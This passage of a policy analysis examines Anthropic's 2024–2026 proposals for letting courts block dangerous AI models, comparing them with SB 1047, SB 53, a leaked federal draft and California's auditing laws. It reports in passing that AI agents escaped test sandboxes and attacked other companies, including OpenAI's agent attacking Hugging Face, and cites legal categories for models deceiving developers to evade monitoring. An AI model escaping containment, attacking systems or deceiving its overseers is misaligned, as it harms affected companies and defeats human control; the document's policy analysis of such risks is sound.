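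Lawmakers amended the bill in mid-August. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. Lawmakers had dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned state agency that would have issued safety guidance, and had substantially narrowed pre-harm enforcement. Anthropic had asked for both changes in July, though many other companies were lobbying too. Lawmakers also moved some of the division's powers to the Government Operations Agency and did not act on Anthropic's complaints about incident reporting and whistleblowers. Amodei concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was not certain.

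He still worried about injunctions, because the attorney general could ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before harm had occurred. He called this power "a vector for overreach".

Two years later, Anthropic recommended that the attorney general be able to seek the same kind of order, also before harm. This contradicts its earlier position less than it seems to, because a review would first have to find a serious risk. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought an injunction over any breach, including of the vague duty to take "reasonable care". But "serious risk" is hardly more precise, so Anthropic's old worry about overreach applies to its own proposal unless lawmakers define the term.

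Amodei also wrote in the August letter that more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. Anthropic sent its letter on court orders 26 months later.

### Disclosure in 2025

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and contains no express power to stop a model. Anthropic welcomed the absence of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it thought had plagued SB 1047. It would have preferred a federal law, but said that AI development would continue whether or not Washington agreed on one.

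SB 53 set a 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents, which Anthropic had requested in July 2024 in place of 72 hours. But the new law had no counterpart to the exception for imminent catastrophes, so Anthropic endorsed a law that was weaker on stopping dangerous models than the one it had offered to support a year earlier.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) later wrote that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had concentrated in this period on measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips because these "felt like all that was possible". That explanation doesn't quite fit 2024. Both houses of the California Legislature passed SB 1047, and Anthropic had opposed its pre-harm enforcement on the merits, as the wrong approach for a young field. Still, Newsom vetoed even the weakened bill, so Amodei had some reason to think that a stricter law couldn't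 be enacted.

### The framework of June 2026

Amodei's essay accompanied the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic released on 10 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time. Anthropic wanted governments eventually to be able to stop, or at least discourage, the release of any model that carried a significant risk of catastrophe. It said the best way to do this was open to debate and offered lawmakers several options.

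In the basic design, a government agency would read each developer's reports and outside evaluations and look for four violations:

- the developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer or the evaluator found that a model, even with its safeguards on, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

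Only the last violation requires a finding that a model is dangerous, so a developer couldn't escape the rules by withholding information from its evaluator. The agency could forbid it to deploy any more models until it had fixed the problem. The agency could also impose fines and, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use.

Anthropic then listed ways to keep the agency from abusing its authority, including making it sue for every remedy. So in June, Anthropic treated the court requirement as optional. Lawmakers could instead let the agency act first and give the developer a fast appeal to a judge. Anthropic also suggested that lawmakers start with a lighter version and reconsider as models grew more capable.

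The framework came out shortly before the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic had court enforcement in mind before that order, although it was already in court with the federal government over other matters. Court enforcement was at first one option among several, but by October it was the only route in both of Anthropic's proposals.

### The draft that Politico published

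On 16 October, the day after Anthropic wrote to Newsom, Politico published a confidential federal bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". But where the framework offered a choice of enforcement powers, the bill generally used the milder one.

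Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. To block a model, the department would have to petition a federal court. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), there would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research and development, the fourth risk category in the June framework, was not a ground for blocking a model, though Hashim says the draft addresses that risk in other ways.

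According to Hashim, the department would have to make its own detailed case to the judge rather than simply hand over the evaluator's report, and the judge would owe no deference to either the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that nothing in it required the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. The developer's lawyers could use that omission to argue against an order, though a judge would be unlikely to ignore the harm, since the whole case would be about it.

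Other critics questioned the evidence the government would have. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected self-certified auditors to compete on price and on how little they bothered their clients. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that the draft would override state safety laws without creating a federal system that could adapt. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, though he preferred the draft's provisions on company security. Gold (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded company, was now on the defensive.

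The draft also contained a preemption clause, under which federal law would override state law. The clause would have displaced SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, but not child safety laws. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make court orders against frontier models even harder to get.

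Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. He said the company had shared the draft with only a few offices and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wanted. He conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds.

In the passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino defended the basic idea of going to court by comparing it to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers, where a judge can act quickly. Mowshowitz replied that federal workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer, so in practice the dangerous activity stops before anyone argues about it. If Anthropic's revised bill included a similar procedure, it would resolve much of the complaint about speed, but the lack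 of deference would still be a problem for the government at the later hearing.

### Amodei's proposals on training

Amodei was already moving beyond the draft in public. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. One of his reasons was that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer. Cimino said these ideas were too new to have gone into the draft.

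At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the government to be able to block risky training as well as the release of finished models. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human work, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The other principles cover risk assessments, mandatory testing, and outside evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee.

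Amodei rejected stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that this was a mistake. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wanted a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate one.

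### Who could stop what

The documents differ on who acts, how much danger they must show and what they can stop.

| Document | Who acts | Threshold | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Wicks, July 2024 | The state | Imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety | Not specified |
| Framework, June 2026 | A government agency, with or without a court | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant risk of catastrophic harm | Deployment of new models and, in extreme cases, use of existing ones |
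| Leaked federal draft, October 2026 | The Commerce Department, through a federal court | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release or use |
| Letter to Newsom, October 2026 | The attorney general, through a court | "Serious risk" in the quoted sentence; near-term catastrophic harm in Politico's account | Release, internal use and further work |
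| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | The government | Major safety risk | Release and risky training |

The letter to Newsom is closest to the federal draft in procedure, since both depend on a judge. Its reach is closer to that of the essay Amodei published six weeks later, because a court that can stop further work on a model can presumably stop its training.

The officials who would go to court also differ. The commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure and runs the department that restricted Anthropic's two models in June, so the company has reason to want a judge to review that department's claims without deference. California's attorney general is elected separately from the governor and has no comparable history with Anthropic. The state's case would also start from an evaluator's finding, while the Commerce Department would have to build its own case. These differences could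 make the California power easier to use, but lawmakers could remove that advantage by copying the federal draft's standard of review.

### A change of view, or the mildest version of a likely power?

Amodei's account supports the first explanation. In 2024 he predicted that stricter rules might suit a more mature industry, and by September 2026 he said he had recently changed his mind about the pace of progress. Circumstances had also changed since July 2024, when Anthropic wrote that most AI systems were not yet capable of catastrophic harm. By the autumn of 2026, agents had broken out of their tests and attacked other companies.

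Amodei's forecast had tied stricter rules to better-established practices, but in June 2026 Anthropic still described the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as young. The science had not matured enough to answer the 2024 objection. Anthropic seems to have decided that the danger was now large enough to justify accepting some mistakes by regulators. That position is reasonable, but it is a different argument from the one Anthropic made in 2024.

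The second explanation is that Anthropic expected governments to take this power anyway and wanted the version least likely to hurt it. Hashim reads the federal draft this way, as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. The timing fits this explanation, because by September senators were debating a bill that would let the government block models and let companies go to court only afterwards. Rozen notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would probably prefer a power that officials can use only after persuading a judge.

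This explanation fits June much less well, when few people in Washington were seriously discussing such a power and Anthropic was willing to let an agency use it without going to court first. It also doesn't fit California well, because Newsom had not asked about court orders. If Anthropic had wanted only to limit the state's power over it, it could have answered only his questions about auditors and kill switches. It might have guessed that the state would go further, as the November recommendations did, but volunteering a power over its own internal work would have been an odd way to protect itself.

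Anthropic probably wanted the power to exist because its view had changed, while self-protection probably explains much of the form it proposed. The case for self-protection would be much weaker if Anthropic now supported a bill that let officials stop a model in an emergency and gave the company a prompt hearing afterwards. Anthropic listed something close to this as an option in June.

### Asking one government while drafting for another

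If Congress had passed the leaked draft, states would have been barred from suspending models over catastrophic risk. That would have cancelled the power Anthropic was asking California to create, which would have let the attorney general ask state courts for such suspensions. Anthropic was showing the bill to congressional offices by September, before it wrote to Newsom. It sent that letter the day before the draft leaked, so the backlash can't explain it.

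The two requests could make sense together if Anthropic meant the California power as a stopgap to protect the public until Congress passed a better law. Anthropic has long said that it would prefer a federal law but doesn't trust Congress to pass one in time. Amodei told Newsom this in August 2024, and the company repeated it when it endorsed SB 53.

But the draft failed the test Anthropic had set in June, when it wrote that Congress should override state law only with a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in its framework. Those measures included ratings or licences for evaluators and an agency able to act on a finding of significant risk. The draft let evaluators certify themselves and required the risk to be imminent. Cimino gave a more practical reason for including preemption: some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't restrain the states.

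Cimino's promised revision would resolve only part of the conflict. His examples of what states should keep were standards for independent evaluators and rules on a lab's capacity to shut down a model, both of which Newsom had asked about. He did not name the power to block a model, but he introduced his examples with "such as" and may not have meant them as a full list.

Amodei went further in early December, in a post on X defending the company's record. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese technology news article that includes a translation of the post, reports him admitting that Anthropic should not have presented the text in a form that looked like a complete bill, and that its preemption clause was too broad. He said the company would support federal rules mainly as a floor that states could exceed. California's power to seek court orders could survive under such a floor,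 provided that Anthropic's revised bill also dropped the ban on states suspending models.

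## How did others react to the letter?

OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on 20 October, five days after Anthropic wrote to him. According to Stanciuc's summary of Politico's reporting, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies but did not recommend letting courts block a model. This is the closest known thing to a response from another developer, but OpenAI probably wasn't responding to Anthropic's proposal, because both companies were answering the governor's executive order and Anthropic's letter stayed private until 27 October. OpenAI had presumably come across the general idea, though, since Politico had published Anthropic's federal draft on 16 October, and that draft also relied on court orders.

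OpenAI's omission of court orders from its list fits the position it took in June, when it published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. Press accounts don't give its reasons, though, and a company can leave court orders off a list without opposing them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines the blueprint provision by provision. OpenAI called for mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before their public release. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), OpenAI also argued that regulators should not decide whether a company can deploy a model. The developer would still make that decision after officials learned how dangerous the model was.

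Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic released the framework in which it said governments should eventually be able to block dangerous models. So three months before Newsom asked for advice, the two companies already disagreed about who should make the final decision on such models.

OpenAI had become friendlier to state regulation. It had opposed California's SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But in August, a month after admitting that its agent had attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to toughen the law. Its stated aim was to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026).

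OpenAI may since have moved further. By early December, its leaders were saying that labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). If a government judged the proof and could refuse it, OpenAI would be accepting roughly the kind of power it had argued against in June, but little would have changed if each lab judged its own proof.

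The overlap between the two sets of recommendations could help California lawmakers. Both developers whose agents had alarmed Newsom accepted on-site outside auditors and a way to turn models off, so other large developers would find it harder to argue that these measures are unworkable. But a lawmaker who added court orders to a bill could cite only Anthropic's support, and would not know whether OpenAI planned to lobby against that provision.

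### Few other responses on the record

Newsom's office did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and Rozen quotes nobody outside Anthropic. There seem to be no published statements about the letter from Google, Meta, an industry association or a member of the California Legislature. The administration responded indirectly on 18 November by recommending that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown themselves, Johnson reported.

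Timing probably explains much of the silence. Politico reported on the letter a week before the midterm elections, when people who follow AI policy had just spent days arguing about Anthropic's federal draft. Three weeks later the state published its own plan, which gave people something more important to respond to. Safety advocates and Governor-elect Becerra quickly backed that plan, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legal scholars also had little to analyze, because press accounts gave few details of the letter. The lack of comment is therefore weak evidence of either support or opposition.

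Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, would have been an obvious person to ask, because Anthropic was proposing to restore part of the power to seek injunctions contained in SB 1047, his 2024 bill. He had already complained that Newsom settled for too little. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and that Wiener considered this a mistake. That suggests he was sympathetic to a stronger law, though he could still dislike the details of Anthropic's version.

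Scott Wiener won't be in Sacramento to carry a bill. In November, voters elected him to Congress, where he joins a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI comprehensively, according to Pho (2026) in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*. Pho adds that a first-term member may have limited influence over the result.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group based in San Francisco, commented on Newsom's executive order but apparently not on the letter. In September, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) welcomed the order in *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, describing it as a way for California to lead a "much-needed dialogue" about people's anxieties over AI. That doesn't imply that the group supports letting courts block models. Its lawyers won a ruling in the 1990s that computer source code is speech, so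 they would probably scrutinize any law that let a judge stop a developer from publishing a model.

AI safety groups said much more, but about the federal draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode and Charlie Bullock of LawAI had both criticised it by 20 October, a week before the letter became public. Their objections apply only partly to the California proposal. Calvin thought the federal draft would make dangerous models harder to stop, so he might well welcome a state law that made them easier to stop. The state-run fund that Anthropic described to Newsom would ease Bullock's worry about auditors competing on price, but not his worry about lenient auditors.

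### Would the proposal favour large companies?

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. In debates about AI, people often use it for the worry that large companies will ask for rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller rivals can't.

Sacks was attacking the plan that Amodei published at the end of November, which included limits on risky training (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He does not seem to have commented on the letter to Newsom. But anyone who shares his view of that plan could raise the same objection to the letter, since both involve outside evaluators and a government power to stop a model.

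*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks said in September that product liability should be used to discipline AI companies, and that the government should not have to approve their models. Under product liability, people harmed by a defective product can sue the company that made it. That autumn he also told CBS News that developers were responsible for making their technology safe, and said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Anthropic had itself preferred liability over enforcement before any harm occurred in 2024, and both positions are weak when a disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

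Sacks's most specific criticism was of the threshold for frontier models in Anthropic's federal draft, which was 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used in training. In a post on 17 October, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part, he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies" but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

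A rough calculation shows why he might worry. On Nvidia's H100 chips, rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of their peak speed, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million. Many startups can raise that much. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies over time.

Rules with fixed costs can favour large companies even if every company faces the same rules. Suppose that hosting auditors and writing two risk reports costs $10 million a year. That would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but half for a startup that takes in $20 million. The startup might give up training its own models and rent one from the larger company.

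But Anthropic's recommendations to Newsom would mostly spare that startup. Stanciuc writes that the auditors would work inside "leading AI companies" and that "large developers" would publish the six-monthly reports. SB 53 already draws a similar distinction. When Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in 2025, he described it in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* as a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies". As enacted, the law sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the one Sacks criticised, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If lawmakers kept those limits, the new costs would fall on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others. Their challengers would be exempt, which weakens the claim that the rules would keep them out of the market.

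This reply is convincing about startups, but it leaves two problems. One is competition among the large companies. Anthropic already writes risk reports and has a policy on outside review, so it would have less to change than a competitor of the same size without either. That is an advantage for Anthropic, although one would expect the same from any rule based on a practice some companies already follow.

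The exemption could also cover a dangerous model. A small company that trained a specialised biology model might create a serious risk while staying far below the thresholds for computing power and revenue. Press accounts don't make clear whether Anthropic wanted the attorney general to be able to take such a company to court. Lawmakers could apply the court power to more companies than the duties to host auditors and publish reports. A startup would then have no compliance costs in an ordinary year, but a judge could still stop its model in an emergency. However, the attorney general would need another source of evidence, because no auditor would be working inside the company.

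### Are the warnings sincere?

Some critics go further than Sacks's point about thresholds and doubt the companies' motives. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted Axios on the AI leaders asking for limits, then added that perhaps "they just want regulation to cement their market position". Fortune had raised the same suspicion in August about OpenAI's request to toughen SB 53, citing the possibility of a "regulatory moat" against competitors.

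The blogger Scott Alexander answered this charge in general terms in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026), published on 15 October, the date of Anthropic's letter, though he was not writing about the letter. He argued that experts with no ties to the companies were just as worried, and that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

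The survey is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear of AI, but it is weaker evidence about any particular law. Someone who sincerely believes AI could kill everyone can still write a bill that suits their employer, perhaps without noticing. Examining the proposal's thresholds, duties and choice of auditor is therefore more useful than examining Amodei's state of mind.

Coverage of Anthropic's policy proposals repeatedly mentioned its planned stock market listing. Rozen wrote that it would be among "the most consequential stock market debuts in years". In September, Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing for the listing while winning the AI race and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. The company therefore had a lot of money at stake in how governments regulate AI, but no public evidence shows whether the listing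 influenced the letter.

Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous, but objected mainly to letting the industry police itself. In the same week, Noah (2026) similarly argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that Trump was a fool to say no regulation was necessary, but that the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both wrote a month before the letter, and Anthropic's proposal to Newsom addresses part of their concern. Public officials, not Anthropic, would decide whether to sue and whether to stop a model. Anthropic would still have a strong influence if lawmakers copied its definitions of a serious risk and an acceptable auditor without consulting anyone else.

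## What do California's frontier AI laws already require?

Lawmakers who wanted to adopt Anthropic's proposal could build on three existing California laws. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, already defines a frontier model and a catastrophic risk, makes large developers report on their models, and puts the attorney general in charge of enforcement. Two more laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, will create a system of state-recognised AI auditors over the next few years. None of the three lets an official or a judge stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

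### Who SB 53 covers

A developer's duties under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depend mainly on its revenue and the computing power it uses for training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would cost roughly $140 million under the earlier calculation's assumptions. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, before the model has passed the threshold.

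A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small lab owned by a large technology company can therefore count as large. An independent startup whose revenue first passes $500 million in March does not count until the following January.

Some dangerous models fall outside the law at any size. A frontier model must be general in its training data, output and uses, so a model trained only on the genomes of viruses would probably not qualify. In the law's findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which might require another law. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

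### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
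- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

These conditions exclude some very harmful events. If thieves used a model to steal $1,000 from each of two million people in separate frauds, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. If a human attacker directed the model at every step in the hypothetical case of the water treatment plants, the company's lawyers could cite the rule on human oversight to argue that the cyberattack fell outside the definition, however many people it poisoned. The state would have a better argument about the agent that escaped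 its test environment, because evading control is on the list.

In other respects, the definition is broader than the threshold in Anthropic's letter, as Politico described it. The harm doesn't have to be near-term. The risk can also come from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the definition covers dangers that arise inside the company before release.

### What developers must publish and report

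A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it uses outside evaluators. But the company chooses the answers. The law sets no minimum level of safety, and a developer could apparently comply with a framework in which it explained that it rarely used outside evaluators. (In November the state recommended setting baseline standards itself, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).)

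A developer must follow the framework it has written. If it promises to withhold any model that could help an amateur make a virus, and then releases such a model, it has broken the law. But it could change the promise first. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, so the public might not learn of the change until after the model is released.

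A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a company can publish both at the same time, leaving outsiders no time to read the report and object before the model is released.

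Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose and submit to the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

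- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

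This list explains why SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The agent apparently injured nobody, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Accounts of the attack describe the agent escaping a sandbox, which isn't necessarily deception. Under the same wording, if a criminal group copied a frontier model's weights, the developer usually wouldn't have to report an incident until somebody got hurt.

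### Employees who report a danger

Under SB 53, the attorney general's main source inside a company is more likely to be an employee than an outside evaluator, who could fill that role under Anthropic's proposal. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and California's general whistleblower law still covers their colleagues. A safety engineer who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee monthly updates on the company's response.

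These employee protections are the only part of SB 53 that provides for injunctions, so the law does not provide for one to stop a model. An employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly quick and easy route to temporary relief from a court, needing to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. An order granting that relief stays in force while the company appeals.

### Can anyone use SB 53 to stop a release?

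SB 53 gives no one the power to block a risky AI model. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or fails to follow its own framework. The remedy is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Even the smallest developer that the law counts as large takes in more than $1 million a day. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the section on penalties doesn't apply to them.

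The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but it can't order a company to act on them.

Under present law, the company in the hypothetical case would not need to have an auditor inside it, so the tests on the water treatment software might never happen. The agent's escape would probably not be a reportable incident, since it hurt nobody. The company could release the model on schedule and publish its transparency report the same day. Even if a worried engineer told the attorney general everything, SB 53 would allow a penalty only if the company had also lied, withheld a document or failed to follow its own framework.

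Adding injunctions to the section on penalties would only partly fill this gap. An injunction usually orders someone to obey a legal duty, and SB 53 contains no duty to keep a dangerous model off the market. A judge could order a company to publish a missing report or keep a promise in its framework. But if the company had filed every document and its framework allowed the release, it would have broken no rule that the judge could enforce. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, so the attorney general might find a suitable duty in consumer protection or public nuisance law.

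### The auditing laws of September 2026

SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with who is qualified to check an AI company's work. In July, *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the first bill, noted that lawmakers had proposed several requirements for independent AI audits but California had enacted none. The September laws didn't change that, because neither makes an AI company hire an auditor.

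Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations. The enacted text, which the legislative tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements and criteria, and procedures for suspending an organisation that falls short. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. Designated organisations will report each year on their methods and relevant changes to their funding.

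The law expressly does not require any developer to use an independent verification organisation or undergo an audit. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it on the California Senate website as a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer might still want an audit for its reputation or its legal defence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could therefore cite an audit as evidence that it had been careful, but the audit would not protect it from liability.

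As late as June, SB 813 included a seven-member commission, with a seat for the attorney general or a deputy, that would have written safety standards for AI models. The enacted law sets requirements for the auditors but no standard for the models. Under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluator who calls a model too dangerous would therefore have no official standard to compare it with, and the developer's lawyers could ask the judge why the evaluator's own standard should count.

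AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, which the agency must set up by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered, but developers don't have to hire them. A registered auditor can't check systems it helped to build, or assign a former employee of the company it is auditing to review work that person was responsible for in the previous 12 months. The people doing an audit can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. If auditors break the rules, the agency can remove them from the registry and refer them to the attorney general.

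Newsom's September order told the agency to speed up this work, as MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reported. His deadlines are eight months earlier than the statute's for the main SB 813 criteria and 13 months earlier for the AB 1405 tasks. But a governor can't change the date a statutory ban begins, so unregistered auditors can keep working until 2029. Even on Newsom's timetable, California will probably have no designated verification organisation before the middle of 2027. If lawmakers required embedded auditors early that year, as some hope to, companies would have no state-designated ones to hire.

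### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, a bill that the Legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and it included a power to stop a model.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to carry out a full shutdown. That meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, including modified versions, but not copies that other people had downloaded and controlled. The developer would also have had to take into account that a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

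Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The ban would have covered internal use too, except for training and evaluation. The attorney general could have enforced all of this with the injunctions that worried Amodei. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a first penalty could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

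Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, but objected to choosing models by their size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large one. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security". Anthropic used a similar phrase about kill switches two years later. He also worried about holding back innovation, and wanted rules based on better evidence of what AI systems could do. He did not single out the shutdown requirement or the court orders.

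The same day, Governor Newsom named experts to advise the state on AI safeguards, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (Governor of California, 2024). He also signed a law requiring the Office of Emergency Services to expand its work on AI threats to critical infrastructure. The advisers' work led to a report on frontier AI policy, and the Legislature cited its principles in SB 53. According to the California Senate website, one of the advisers' main recommendations was independent third-party evaluation, which SB 53 left out and SB 813 made possible but voluntary.

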